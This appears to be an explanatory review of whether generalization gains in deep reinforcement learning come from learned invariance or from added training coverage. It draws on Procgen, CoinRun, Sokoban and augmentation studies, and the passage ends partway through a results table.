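# Whether generalization gains in reinforcement learning reflect learned invariance or added training diversity

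## The two explanations and how they differ

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It learns a policy, which is a function that takes an observation (in a video game, the pixels on the screen) and returns a probability for each available action.

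For a long time, researchers trained and tested agents in the same environment, often an old Atari game, which hid poor generalization. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) reported that agents that had mastered ten levels of a game often failed badly on the eleventh because they had overfitted, meaning they had learned details peculiar to their training levels. Researchers have since found many methods that help agents generalize, including more training levels, larger networks, altered training images, and penalties or noise during training.

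Why these methods help is much less settled. One explanation is that the agent has learned to ignore features that don't matter (invariance). The other is that training has included more of what the test contains (coverage). The difference matters when an agent meets something absent from its training levels. If a wall has a colour outside the game's palette, an agent that ignores wall colour will cope, but one that has only trained on every colour in the palette may not.

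### How researchers test generalization

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) organises the field around the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process models one environment, using states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. The contextual version adds a context, which the environment draws at the start of each episode and keeps fixed throughout. The context can affect where the agent starts, what it sees, how the environment responds and what earns reward. In a game with generated levels, the context is the random seed that determines the level, so each context is one level and the whole game is the contextual process.

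An experimenter chooses a set of training levels and a set of test levels, lets the agent learn on the training set only, and then scores it on the test set with no further learning. In the standard case one generator makes both sets, so training and test levels come from the same distribution and the agent has simply seen a finite sample of it. Write $R(\pi, C)$ for the return (total reward per episode) that policy $\pi$ averages over a set of levels $C$. The generalization gap is

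$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games introduced by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A generator sets each level's layout and artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and picks among 15 actions. The recommended test of generalization trains the agent on 500 levels in hard mode, or 200 in easy mode, and scores it on the full distribution of levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the easy version, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on an unlimited stream of later ones.

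CoinRun is the oldest game in the suite. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The only reward comes from reaching the coin. For one network that Cobbe and colleagues tried, increasing the number of training levels from 100 to 16,000 raised the share of unseen levels solved from 67% to 98%. The usual training algorithm for CoinRun and the rest of Procgen is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and limits how much any one update can change the policy.

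In Procgen, a single seed sets everything about a level, which limits the benchmark's use for deciding between invariance and coverage. Researchers can't keep a layout and change only its background without modifying the generator, so the number of training levels is almost the only thing they can vary. Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks of this kind because researchers can't use them to measure generalization one factor at a time.

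The gap can also be misread, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the test return is also good. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with random play on eight Procgen games. In Heist, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on training levels, where random play scores 3.54. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The gap of almost four points is real, but the agents showed no measurable transfer to unseen levels, and a method could shrink that gap just by doing worse on the training levels.

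How an agent picks its actions also affects its score. Keshari trained Miner agents for 8 million steps and tested the same networks on the same unseen levels in two ways. They scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy's probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, against a floor of 1.17. Anyone comparing two generalization gaps should first check that both experimenters used the same rule for picking actions.

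### What each explanation claims

A nuisance factor is a feature of the observation, such as a background theme, that can change without changing the best action. Let $T$ be an alteration that changes only the nuisance factor. A policy is invariant to that factor when, for every observation $o$ and every action $a$,

$$\pi(a \mid T(o)) = \pi(a \mid o),$$

and when this holds for every value that $T$ can put in, including values that no training level showed.

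An agent that has learned twenty themes one at a time and plays correctly in each takes the same action in all twenty, so it will look invariant to anyone who checks only those twenty. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about augmentation, which means altering training observations (by cropping or recolouring them, say) while treating the right action as unchanged or changed in a known way. Training on altered copies doesn't guarantee invariance in general, because the network may become invariant only approximately, or only on the kind of data it trained on.

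Coverage is how much of the test distribution the training data contains or closely resembles. It applies both to levels and to states within them, since an agent might repeat one path through each of 10,000 levels or explore every part of 50. With a fixed training budget, adding levels leaves less training time for each. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the CoinRun work, gives an average episode length of 100 steps, so a run of 256 million steps contains about 2.5 million episodes. That is about 25,000 visits per level with 100 levels, or 160 with 16,000.

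Level count is therefore only a proxy for coverage, and sometimes a poor one, because a generator that produces near-copies raises the count but adds very little coverage. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents on up to 50,000 generated Super Mario levels. They list as a limitation that they varied the number of levels without measuring their diversity.

Suppose a method raises test return. On the invariance explanation, the method removed the nuisance factor's effect on the agent's actions. On the coverage explanation, the actions may depend on the factor as much as before, but the agent has learned the right response to more of the values that the test contains. Augmentation fits either explanation. Kirk and colleagues note that one can view the altered images as additional data or as a way to enforce an invariance.

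Another possibility is that the method simply makes training work better. Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO, trains the network that predicts future reward separately from the policy, so the prediction can improve for longer without making the policy overfit. It raises test return on Procgen, although nothing in its design targets backgrounds or adds levels. Augmentation may have a similar effect. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers and separated three effects of augmentation: it supplies extra data, encourages invariance, and adds randomness to training, which steers the network towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

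A rise in training return with an unchanged generalization gap is not a reliable sign of better optimization, because added coverage can also raise training return. In many Procgen games, training return increases once the training set grows past a certain size, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to the easier levels serving as a curriculum for the harder ones.

### A toy example with twenty themes

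Suppose every level of a game shows one of 20 background themes, all equally likely, and the theme doesn't affect what the agent should do. Suppose also that training on one level is enough to play perfectly in that level's theme, and that the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Two agents train on the same $n$ levels. The theme-blind agent learns one rule and applies it in every theme. The lookup agent has no invariance. It learns a separate rule for each theme it meets in training and loses in every other theme.

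A random level lacks a given theme with probability 0.95, and all $n$ levels lack it with probability $0.95^n$. The lookup agent's expected test return equals the expected share of themes it has seen, which is therefore $1 - 0.95^n$. Its training return is always 1, so its expected gap is $0.95^n$.

| Training levels | Lookup agent, test return | Lookup agent, gap | Theme-blind agent, test return |
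|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 35.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 100% |

The agents are easy to tell apart at 10 levels, but at 100 levels a few hundred test episodes would probably not separate them. The lookup agent's gap closes smoothly between those points, as it would if the agent were learning to generalize, but the agent still treats theme 7 and theme 8 as unrelated problems. Testing on a 21st theme, outside the generator's list, would separate the agents at once, because the theme-blind agent would still win every time and the lookup agent would never win.

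Suppose the lookup agent trains on only 10 levels, but an augmentation replaces each level's own theme with 10 themes drawn at random from the generator's 20. The agent now sees 100 random draws of a theme, so its expected test return rises from 40.1% to 99.4%, even though it has learned no invariance.

The exchange rate puts a size on such a gain. Geiping and colleagues fit one curve, $f_{\text{ref}}(x)$, to the accuracy of networks trained on $x$ images without augmentation, and another, $f_{\text{aug}}(x)$, to networks trained with it. The augmentation is then worth

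$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big) - x$$

extra images. In words: find how much plain data would match the augmented score, and subtract the data already in hand. In their experiments a strong mix of random distortions, applied to 50,000 images, was worth about 100,000 more. In reinforcement learning the natural unit is the level, and the repainting in the toy game is worth 90 levels.

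Suppose a different method made the agent theme-blind with 10 training levels. The lookup agent needs 90 levels to come within a percentage point of a theme-blind agent, so this method would be worth at least 80 extra levels. The two exchange rates are about the same, even though this gain comes wholly from invariance and the other wholly from coverage. A large exchange rate is therefore good evidence that a method is useful, but almost no evidence of which explanation is right.

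When Geiping and colleagues tested on corrupted images, some augmentations were worth more than any number of additional ordinary images. Even this unlimited exchange rate doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they attribute it to coverage: the distortions widened the range of the training data until it included the corruptions. In the toy example, the equivalent would be an augmentation that happened to paint levels in the 21st theme.

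The toy game makes lookup seem more effective than it would be in real games, where many things vary together. Three independent factors with 20 values each give 8,000 combinations, and 500 levels would cover only about 6% of them. An agent that does well on unseen levels of such a game can't be using a lookup table of whole combinations, so it must apply something it learned from some combinations to others. This is still weaker than invariance, since the agent might handle each factor's 20 values separately and fail on a new value.

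Accounts of real agents include something like the lookup agent. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that works out internally which training level it is in and then follows a policy specific to that level. In the paper's example maze, blue tiles lead to the goal. An agent can learn to follow the tiles, or it can recognise a training maze from its first view and head straight to where it remembers the goal being. Relying on memory is sometimes faster in training, but it fails in a new maze that opens with the same view.

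### When diversity produces invariance

Invariance and coverage can both be at work. Each added theme makes the lookup agent's table longer, while a single shared rule stays the same size, so a network of limited size may at some point learn the rule instead. Garcin and colleagues similarly argue that adding levels and augmenting observations both make it harder for a network of fixed capacity to identify any one level. In that case, added coverage improves generalization by leading the network to learn invariance.

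In a simple example from Weltevrede and colleagues, a simulated robot arm has to move its hand to a goal, and levels differ in the angle at which the arm's shoulder sits around that goal. The correct joint movements don't depend on the angle. They trained new networks to copy an already trained agent, using data from two, four or eight evenly spaced angles, and then tested them at arbitrary angles. Return on the training levels stayed near 1.17 regardless of the number of angles, but test return rose from 0.39 with two angles to 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight.

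Most of the test angles never appeared in training, so the networks trained on eight angles must have generalised beyond the rotations they had seen. But with eight training angles, every test case is within 22.5 degrees of a training case, compared with 90 degrees for two. The same paper defines $\kappa$ as the largest distance from any possible rotation to the nearest one in the training data, so a smaller $\kappa$ means better coverage. Its theory considers an idealised average over infinitely many networks, trained on every rotated copy that the chosen set of angles allows. A new rotation can change this average's output by at most $\kappa$ times a quantity that doesn't depend on the rotation. In this setting, better coverage lowers the limit on how far the policy can depart from invariance.

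In a follow-up experiment, the levels differed in the arm's starting pose as well as its angle. The experimenters kept the same four training levels but added data from more starting poses within them. Test return rose from 0.39 to 0.48 when they chose the added poses to complete the rotational symmetry, and to 0.49 when they drew them at random. If the benefit had come from showing the network the symmetry, the random poses should have done worse. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that the benefits of augmentation extend well beyond teaching a symmetry. The result is also consistent with the added data simply covering more states, without the network learning any invariance, and we can't tell from test return alone which explanation is right.

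The useful question is therefore how much of each gain would remain if the agent's sensitivity to the nuisance factor had not changed, and how much would remain if the training data had covered no more of the test than before. An experimenter can investigate this by testing on a value absent from training, or by changing the method while holding the set of training values fixed. The answer may well differ from game to game, even for a single method. Random recolouring can cover every background in a list of 20, but when a game draws its colours from a continuous range, the agent has to generalize from the colours it has seen to those it hasn't.

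## What happens with more training levels and larger networks

Adding training levels is the most direct way to add coverage. Changing the network while keeping the same levels appears to be a way to improve an agent without adding coverage. Because each change has several effects in practice, comparing them separates coverage from invariance less clearly than it would if each had only one.

### The CoinRun sweep

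Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on nine sets of levels. Eight sets held between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth had no limit, and an agent training on it encountered roughly 2 million different levels, almost never the same one twice. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers ran the experiment five times, generating new training sets each time, and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes.

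They compared two networks. Nature-CNN, a design from earlier work on Atari games, has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns. IMPALA-CNN has 15 such layers and residual connections, which carry a signal around a layer as well as through it. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN's lead on test |
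|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 | −0.2 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 15.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 17.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 13.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 11.1 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 10.2 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 8.3 |

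With 100 training levels, the deeper network, IMPALA-CNN, has no advantage. Both agents solve nearly every training level and about two thirds of the unseen ones. IMPALA-CNN's advantage grows to 17.5 points with 4,000 levels, then shrinks to 8.3 with unlimited levels. An agent that never sees a level twice has no fixed set to overfit, so the 8.3 points can't come from a smaller generalization gap and instead reflect IMPALA-CNN learning to play better in the same number of steps.

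The lead at any level count splits into two parts:

$$\text{lead on test} = \text{lead on training levels} + \text{difference between the gaps}.$$

At 500 levels, 1.3 points of the lead come from higher training performance and 8.4 from a smaller generalization gap. The split is 7.5 and 10.0 at 4,000 levels, and 8.8 and 1.4 at 16,000. The gap part stays at 8 to 10 points between 500 and 4,000 levels, then shrinks as both networks' gaps close. The training part grows because Nature-CNN can no longer fit its own training levels as well. The lead peaks at 4,000 levels because both parts are large there, so explaining the peak doesn't require a special level count at which depth produces invariance.

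This is also hardly a comparison of sizes, because the two networks have nearly the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) puts them at about 600,000 and 622,000. The networks do differ greatly in depth. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a deeper and wider version, IMPALA-Large, which did better still with 500 levels and with unlimited levels, but they saw diminishing returns from even larger networks.

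The number of extra training levels Nature-CNN needs to match IMPALA-CNN depends on how many levels IMPALA-CNN is trained on, so any single figure should be given with that level count. With 100 levels, IMPALA-CNN has no advantage. With 1,000 levels it scores 84.8%, and Nature-CNN needs a little over 8,000 levels to match that, more than 7,000 extra. With 2,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN scores higher than Nature-CNN does with unlimited levels, so no number of extra levels would close the gap within the same training budget.

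### Fewer visits to each level

With a fixed number of steps, more levels also mean fewer visits to each. The unlimited run used about 2 million levels, one per episode. The same number of episodes gives about 20,000 visits per level with 100 levels and 125 with 16,000, slightly fewer than the average episode length quoted earlier would suggest. Test return doesn't drop towards the bottom of the table, as it should if the loss of repetition did serious harm. Both networks score best on unseen levels when they almost never repeat a level in training, so CoinRun agents don't seem to need repeated practice on a level to learn the game.

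At the top of the table, the worry is the reverse, that an agent with 100 levels keeps training on them long after it can solve them. Some of its overfitting may come from those extra visits rather than from the small number of levels. Holding visits constant at 125 per level wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with 100 levels would then train for only about 1.6 million steps and would probably still play poorly. A better check would be to test each agent repeatedly during training and compare agents at the same training return.

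*RLVE* (2025) supports the view that variety matters more than volume, though its evidence comes from language models. The models trained by reinforcement learning on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, each of which can generate unlimited problems with answers that a program can check. Scores on held-out environments rose with the number of training environments, and extra data from a single environment was not enough. Each environment is a whole type of problem, so two environments differ much more than two CoinRun levels do.

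### Platforms and mazes

Cobbe and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on two more games. Both require memory, so they gave IMPALA-CNN an LSTM, which carries information from one time step to the next. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent must explore a larger level to find several scattered coins. It earns a reward of 1 for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all. Agents trained on this game for 2 billion steps.

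| Training levels | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The gap between training and test return has nearly closed by 6,400 levels, but test return rises another 4.5 points as the number of levels grows further. Reduced overfitting can't explain that gain, because so little overfitting remained. The researchers again attribute it to the curriculum that easier levels provide.

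The agents in this table had also not finished learning. With unlimited levels, training converged only after about 6 billion steps, at a return of around 20. Level count may affect both how quickly these agents learn and what they eventually learn, and a sweep that stops at 2 billion steps can't separate the two effects.

In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it and searches for a goal in a maze up to 25 cells across. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of the training mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still almost 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and closed only at around 128,000. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN's gap was 0.3 points with 16,000 training levels.

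I find the maze result the most useful of the three for the invariance question, because the mazes contain so little to ignore.

Every cell in a maze is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, so what agents gain from extra mazes is unlikely to be the ability to ignore scenery. The maze curve still has the same general shape as CoinRun's, so a rising curve in CoinRun is poor evidence that agents there have learned to ignore scenery.

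### The Procgen sweep

Cobbe and colleagues extended the sweep to all 16 Procgen games, training agents on 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with four runs per setting. In almost every game, agents strongly overfitted to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

A closed gap between training and test performance can reflect both coverage of backgrounds and generalization to new layouts. Each game draws the backgrounds and artwork for its training and test levels from the same pool, though some games have more varied pools than others. An agent trained on 10,000 levels has probably seen most of its game's pool, so it could do well on test levels without any invariance to backgrounds, like the lookup agent in the toy example. But there are far too many possible mazes for 10,000 levels to cover, so an agent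 that closes the gap in a maze game must have learned something about layouts that carries over to new ones.

With very small training sets, agents may also fail to learn even the levels they have. Cobbe and colleagues chose one difficult level in each of eight games and trained PPO on it alone. After 200 million steps the average return was zero in all eight, because an agent acting at random almost never reached a reward to learn from. With a wide range of levels, some are easy enough to get learning started. More levels then help by making exploration easier, not by producing invariance or making training more like the test. Exploration may not be the only obstacle. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Skipper, an agent that plans through intermediate checkpoints, also performed poorly in training when it had only one task. This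 is probably because its checkpoint generator can't learn from a single task to separate the task's context from the other information it needs.

In another experiment, agents played the levels of each game's easy version in a fixed order instead of at random, moving to the next level after a success and ending the episode after a failure. Episodes could continue indefinitely, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the order at test time, they found that the same agents had learned almost nothing general about the game. This shows that training return can be very misleading, but it fits both explanations. Twenty levels cover very little of the test distribution, and they also give an agent little incentive to learn a general rule instead of memorizing a route.

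For network size, the researchers compared Nature-CNN with three versions of IMPALA-CNN, multiplying the number of channels (pattern detectors) in each layer by 1, 2 or 4. Doubling the channels roughly quadruples the parameters. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. Larger networks did better on unseen levels after training on 500 levels. They also learned faster when training on unlimited levels, so at least part of the benefit is again faster learning. The comparison covered only 500 and unlimited levels, so it can't show whether the benefit peaks at an intermediate number of levels, as it did in CoinRun.

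Larger networks also learn faster in other settings. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured an agent's performance as the least computation any model in a family would need to reach the same return. This measure followed a power law in both model size and the amount of interaction with the environment.

Outside Procgen, the effect of capacity is less regular. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports experiments in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game with generated levels. Test return rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and the generalization gap became narrow at about 1,000 seeds. Enlarging the network's final layer improved results on a task that rewards the game score, but not on one where the agent must find the staircase.

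### Changing the network with the levels held fixed

The puzzle game Sokoban offers a more direct test of how network size and level count interact. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained two versions of a recurrent convolutional network on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. The smaller had one layer and made one pass through it per move. The larger had three layers, made three passes per move, and had about 300,000 more parameters.

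The larger network had the smaller generalization gap at every level count. With 10,000 levels, its gap was 6.5 percentage points, versus 33.5 for the smaller network. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra capacity mainly makes memorizing easier. With only 1,000 levels, both networks did worse even on the training levels, which Guez and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exploring without a range of easier puzzles.

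Because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, a network that learns faster gets further into each level and meets more states. A better network can therefore increase coverage even on the same levels. Guez and colleagues largely addressed this objection by training the same two networks to imitate an expert's moves on the training levels, so that the expert decided which states appeared in the data. Both networks reached similar training errors on small datasets, but the larger one was more accurate on the test set.

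The network's design therefore affects what it learns from given data. In Sokoban, though, the larger network may have learned a better way of solving puzzles rather than the ability to ignore an irrelevant feature. The researchers trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. The larger network's success rate fell by 3.5% and the smaller one's by 18.5%. Giving the networks extra time steps before their first move also improved results on harder levels by about 5%. Both findings suggest that the networks learned a procedure that runs over several steps, which is a third possible explanation alongside invariance and coverage.

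### Features that change with the level

Song and colleagues wanted a setting where agents could overfit only to appearance. They began with an example from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling game with 47 training levels. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, showed that agents relied heavily on the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. These change steadily as the character advances, so they predict progress through a familiar level. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target training return. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, test return rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN.

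They then built artificial levels on the same principle. The rules of the environment and its underlying state $s$ work the same way in every level, and the agent observes

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f$ is a view of the state that is the same in every level, $g_\theta$ is a view that changes with the level number $\theta$, and $h$ joins the two. Either view may contain all the information the agent needs, but only $f$ remains useful in a new level. The generalization gap in this setting comes entirely from the agent relying on $g_\theta$.

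The simplest version uses a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. The two views are matrix products, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, with $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$, so that neither loses information. By default the common view has 100 numbers and the level-specific one has 1,000. The agent's action is $a = Ko$, where $K$ is a matrix that it learns. If the best action is $a = Ps$, then in a single training level every policy of the form

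$$K = \big[\,\alpha P W_c^\top \;\;\; (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top\,\big]$$

is perfect, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Only $\alpha = 1$ ignores the level-specific view. In a new level with a different matrix $W_{\theta'}$, the second block of $K$ multiplies the wrong view and contributes errors. Training return can't distinguish these policies, because they all earn the same.

Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version that gradient descent on one level can't remove the level-specific part. This is because each step adds the same matrix to both blocks, multiplied by $W_c^\top$ in one and $W_\theta^\top$ in the other. Starting from $K = 0$, the two blocks grow together and training ends at $\alpha = 1/2$.

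The calculation extends to $n$ levels if their level-specific views are unrelated, which is nearly true when those views have many dimensions. Every level then pushes the common block in the same direction, while only one level pushes each level-specific contribution. The common view ends up producing $n/(n+1)$ of the correct response. With one training level, the agent makes half the right correction in a new level, and with nine it makes 90% of it. So in this simple case, greater diversity gradually produces invariance, though the invariance is never complete.

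The researchers then changed the network while keeping the levels fixed. They replaced $K$ with a product of several matrices, $K_0K_1\cdots K_j$. A product of matrices is still a single matrix, so the extra layers don't let the agent represent new policies. Even so, adding layers and widening them both reduced the generalization gap. The researchers call this implicit regularization, meaning that the shape of the network steers gradient descent towards a simpler solution without an explicit penalty. Coverage and exploration can't explain the result, because the training levels were the same and the method used exact gradients with no sampling. This result is the clearest evidence in this group that changing the network can make a policy less dependent on a nuisance factor.

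The effect was less reliable in harder settings. On standard simulated control tasks with ten training levels, wider or deeper networks often improved test return, but the benefit depended on the task and the activation function. In an image version, where $f$ generated half of each image and $g_\theta$ generated the other half, Nature-CNN, IMPALA-CNN and IMPALA-Large ranked in the same order as in CoinRun, with IMPALA-Large best.

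In a memorization test, the agents saw only the $g_\theta$ half, so there was no general rule to learn. In the linear control problem, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorize two but not five, and IMPALA-Large could not memorize even two. The networks that generalized better were thus worse at memorizing, despite having more parameters. This pattern doesn't fully hold in CoinRun, where IMPALA-CNN solved 99.4% of its 100 training levels and generalized no better than Nature-CNN. Real levels may have features that are easier to memorize than a random projection.

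Song and colleagues also trained larger image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all scored 10 out of 10 in training, but test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on the test, so tripling the depth did not improve the score. Architecture can therefore affect test scores even at 100 levels, although the choice between Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN made no difference.

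In their last CoinRun experiment, wider and deeper fully connected networks did better, which they took as support for implicit regularization. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents trained on unlimited levels. There was no fixed set of levels to overfit, and faster learning would produce the same result.

### Recent work on network design

In 2025 and 2026, researchers paid more attention to where a network's parameters are than to how many it has. IMPALA-CNN has 626,256 parameters for a standard Procgen image, and 84% of them are in the layer that follows the convolutions. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) shrank that layer by adding global average pooling before it, which averages each channel over the whole image. Its largest network scored 17% higher on unseen Procgen levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters.

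Averaging over the image discards most information about where things are, which makes the network somewhat insensitive to position. Trumpp and colleagues tested this in Bigfish, a game in which a fish eats smaller fish. When they shifted the characters against a still background, the pooled network's action probabilities changed much less than IMPALA-CNN's. Across Procgen, the pooled network's advantage was also largest in games where the view doesn't follow the player and the player's position on the screen therefore varies most.

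This comes close to the evidence needed to support the invariance explanation, because the training levels stayed the same, sensitivity to a particular change fell, and the gains appeared mostly where that change matters. But pooling also removes most of the parameters in an oversized layer, which may make training more stable. The pooled network also did better with unlimited levels, so a smaller generalization gap does not explain all of its advantage. Testing a network with the same reduction in parameters but full sensitivity to position would help separate these effects.

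Image resolution also affects generalization. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the same Procgen levels at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, the best pooled network scored 0.674 on unseen levels after training on 200 levels, compared with 0.527 for the best IMPALA-CNN. For the widest pooled network, raising the resolution from lowest to highest cut the generalization gap from about 0.3 to 0.23. The biggest gains came in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot.

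Higher-resolution images let the agent see details that a 64-by-64 image blurs, which may keep it from relying on coarse patterns found only in the training levels. They do this without adding levels or specifying what the agent should ignore. The gains were smaller with unlimited training levels, so higher resolution seems to help most when levels are scarce. It still helped the pooled network when levels were unlimited, which suggests that part of the benefit is better perception.

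The oversized layer also hurts performance outside Procgen. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks up to eight times the usual width on Atari games. Widening the whole network hurt performance about as much as widening only the connection between the convolutions and the later layers. These agents train and test in the same environment, so the harm is at least partly a problem with learning rather than generalization.

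Comparisons between architectures also need a check against random play. In Heist, Keshari found that after 25 million steps IMPALA-CNN had a generalization gap of 4.47 and a variant that combines features at several scales had a gap of 3.41, a statistically significant difference. But on unseen levels, IMPALA-CNN scored only about 2.7 and the variant about 3.3, while random play scores 3.15, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the variant generalizes better.

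Other recent experiments vary capacity or architecture together with the number of training tasks. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports that simulated humanoid agents improved on three shared tasks as the number of training tasks grew, and that the trend was strongest for the largest models. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) compares two controllers trained on 25, 50, 75 or 100 differently shaped robots and tested on new ones. The better controller's lead grew with the number of training robots, especially on sloping ground. Both results resemble the first half of the CoinRun table, where a better network gained more from each increase in variety. The second experiment had only 100 training robots, so it can't show whether the lead would shrink again once variety was plentiful.

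## How much augmentation and regularization help at different level counts

An experimenter can also keep the network and levels fixed and change the training, either by augmenting the images or by adding a penalty or noise (regularization). If these methods have the same effect as extra levels, they should help less once real levels are plentiful. The invariance and coverage explanations both predict that decline, so finding it wouldn't show which is right. It would show how far a method can replace real levels, which few researchers have measured directly.

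### How altered images enter training

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest approach, RAD. It randomly alters the images the agent has collected and trains on the altered images, with no other change to the learning algorithm. With PPO, different parts of a batch get different alterations, but these stay the same from one time step to the next so that objects don't seem to jump about.

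They tried ten alterations. Five change the geometry:

- Cropping cuts out a random patch.
- Translation places the whole image at a random position in a larger blank frame.
- Windowing blanks everything outside a random window.
- Flipping mirrors the image.
- Rotation turns it by a multiple of 90 degrees.

Three augmentations change the colours. Grayscale removes them, colour jitter shifts them, and random convolution passes the image through a filter with random settings. The last two cover part of the image with a patch, which is black in cutout and randomly coloured in cutout-colour.

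Every alteration assumes something about the game. Flipping the image of a character that has to run right produces one that has to run left, so it teaches the wrong action unless the recorded action changes too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes mild alterations, which preserve everything the agent needs, from strong ones, which imitate expected differences between training and test. Cropping around a centred robot is mild, and recolouring is strong. Strong alterations add more diversity but can make learning unstable.

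Augmentation can also help when there are no unseen levels. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, agents train and test in the same environment. After 500,000 steps, a walking robot trained from plain images had a return of 42, compared with 918 for one trained on random crops. Laskin and colleagues tested the two parts of cropping separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from shifting the image rather than hiding its edges. In some tasks, two pixels of room to shift were enough. These gains come from faster learning, which may also explain some of the gains on unseen Procgen levels.

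### Results with 100 and 200 levels

Laskin and colleagues tested eight of the alterations on three Procgen games in easy mode: Bigfish, StarPilot (a side-scrolling shooter) and Jumper (in which the agent searches a map for a carrot). They trained each agent for 20 million steps and averaged the results over three runs. The table shows test return, and its last column averages the gain over all eight alterations, including the harmful ones.

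| Game | Training levels | Plain PPO | Best alteration | Best gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 (crop) | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| Bigfish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 (crop) | +2.4 | −1.4 |
| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 22.4 (cutout-colour) | +4.4 | −3.5 |
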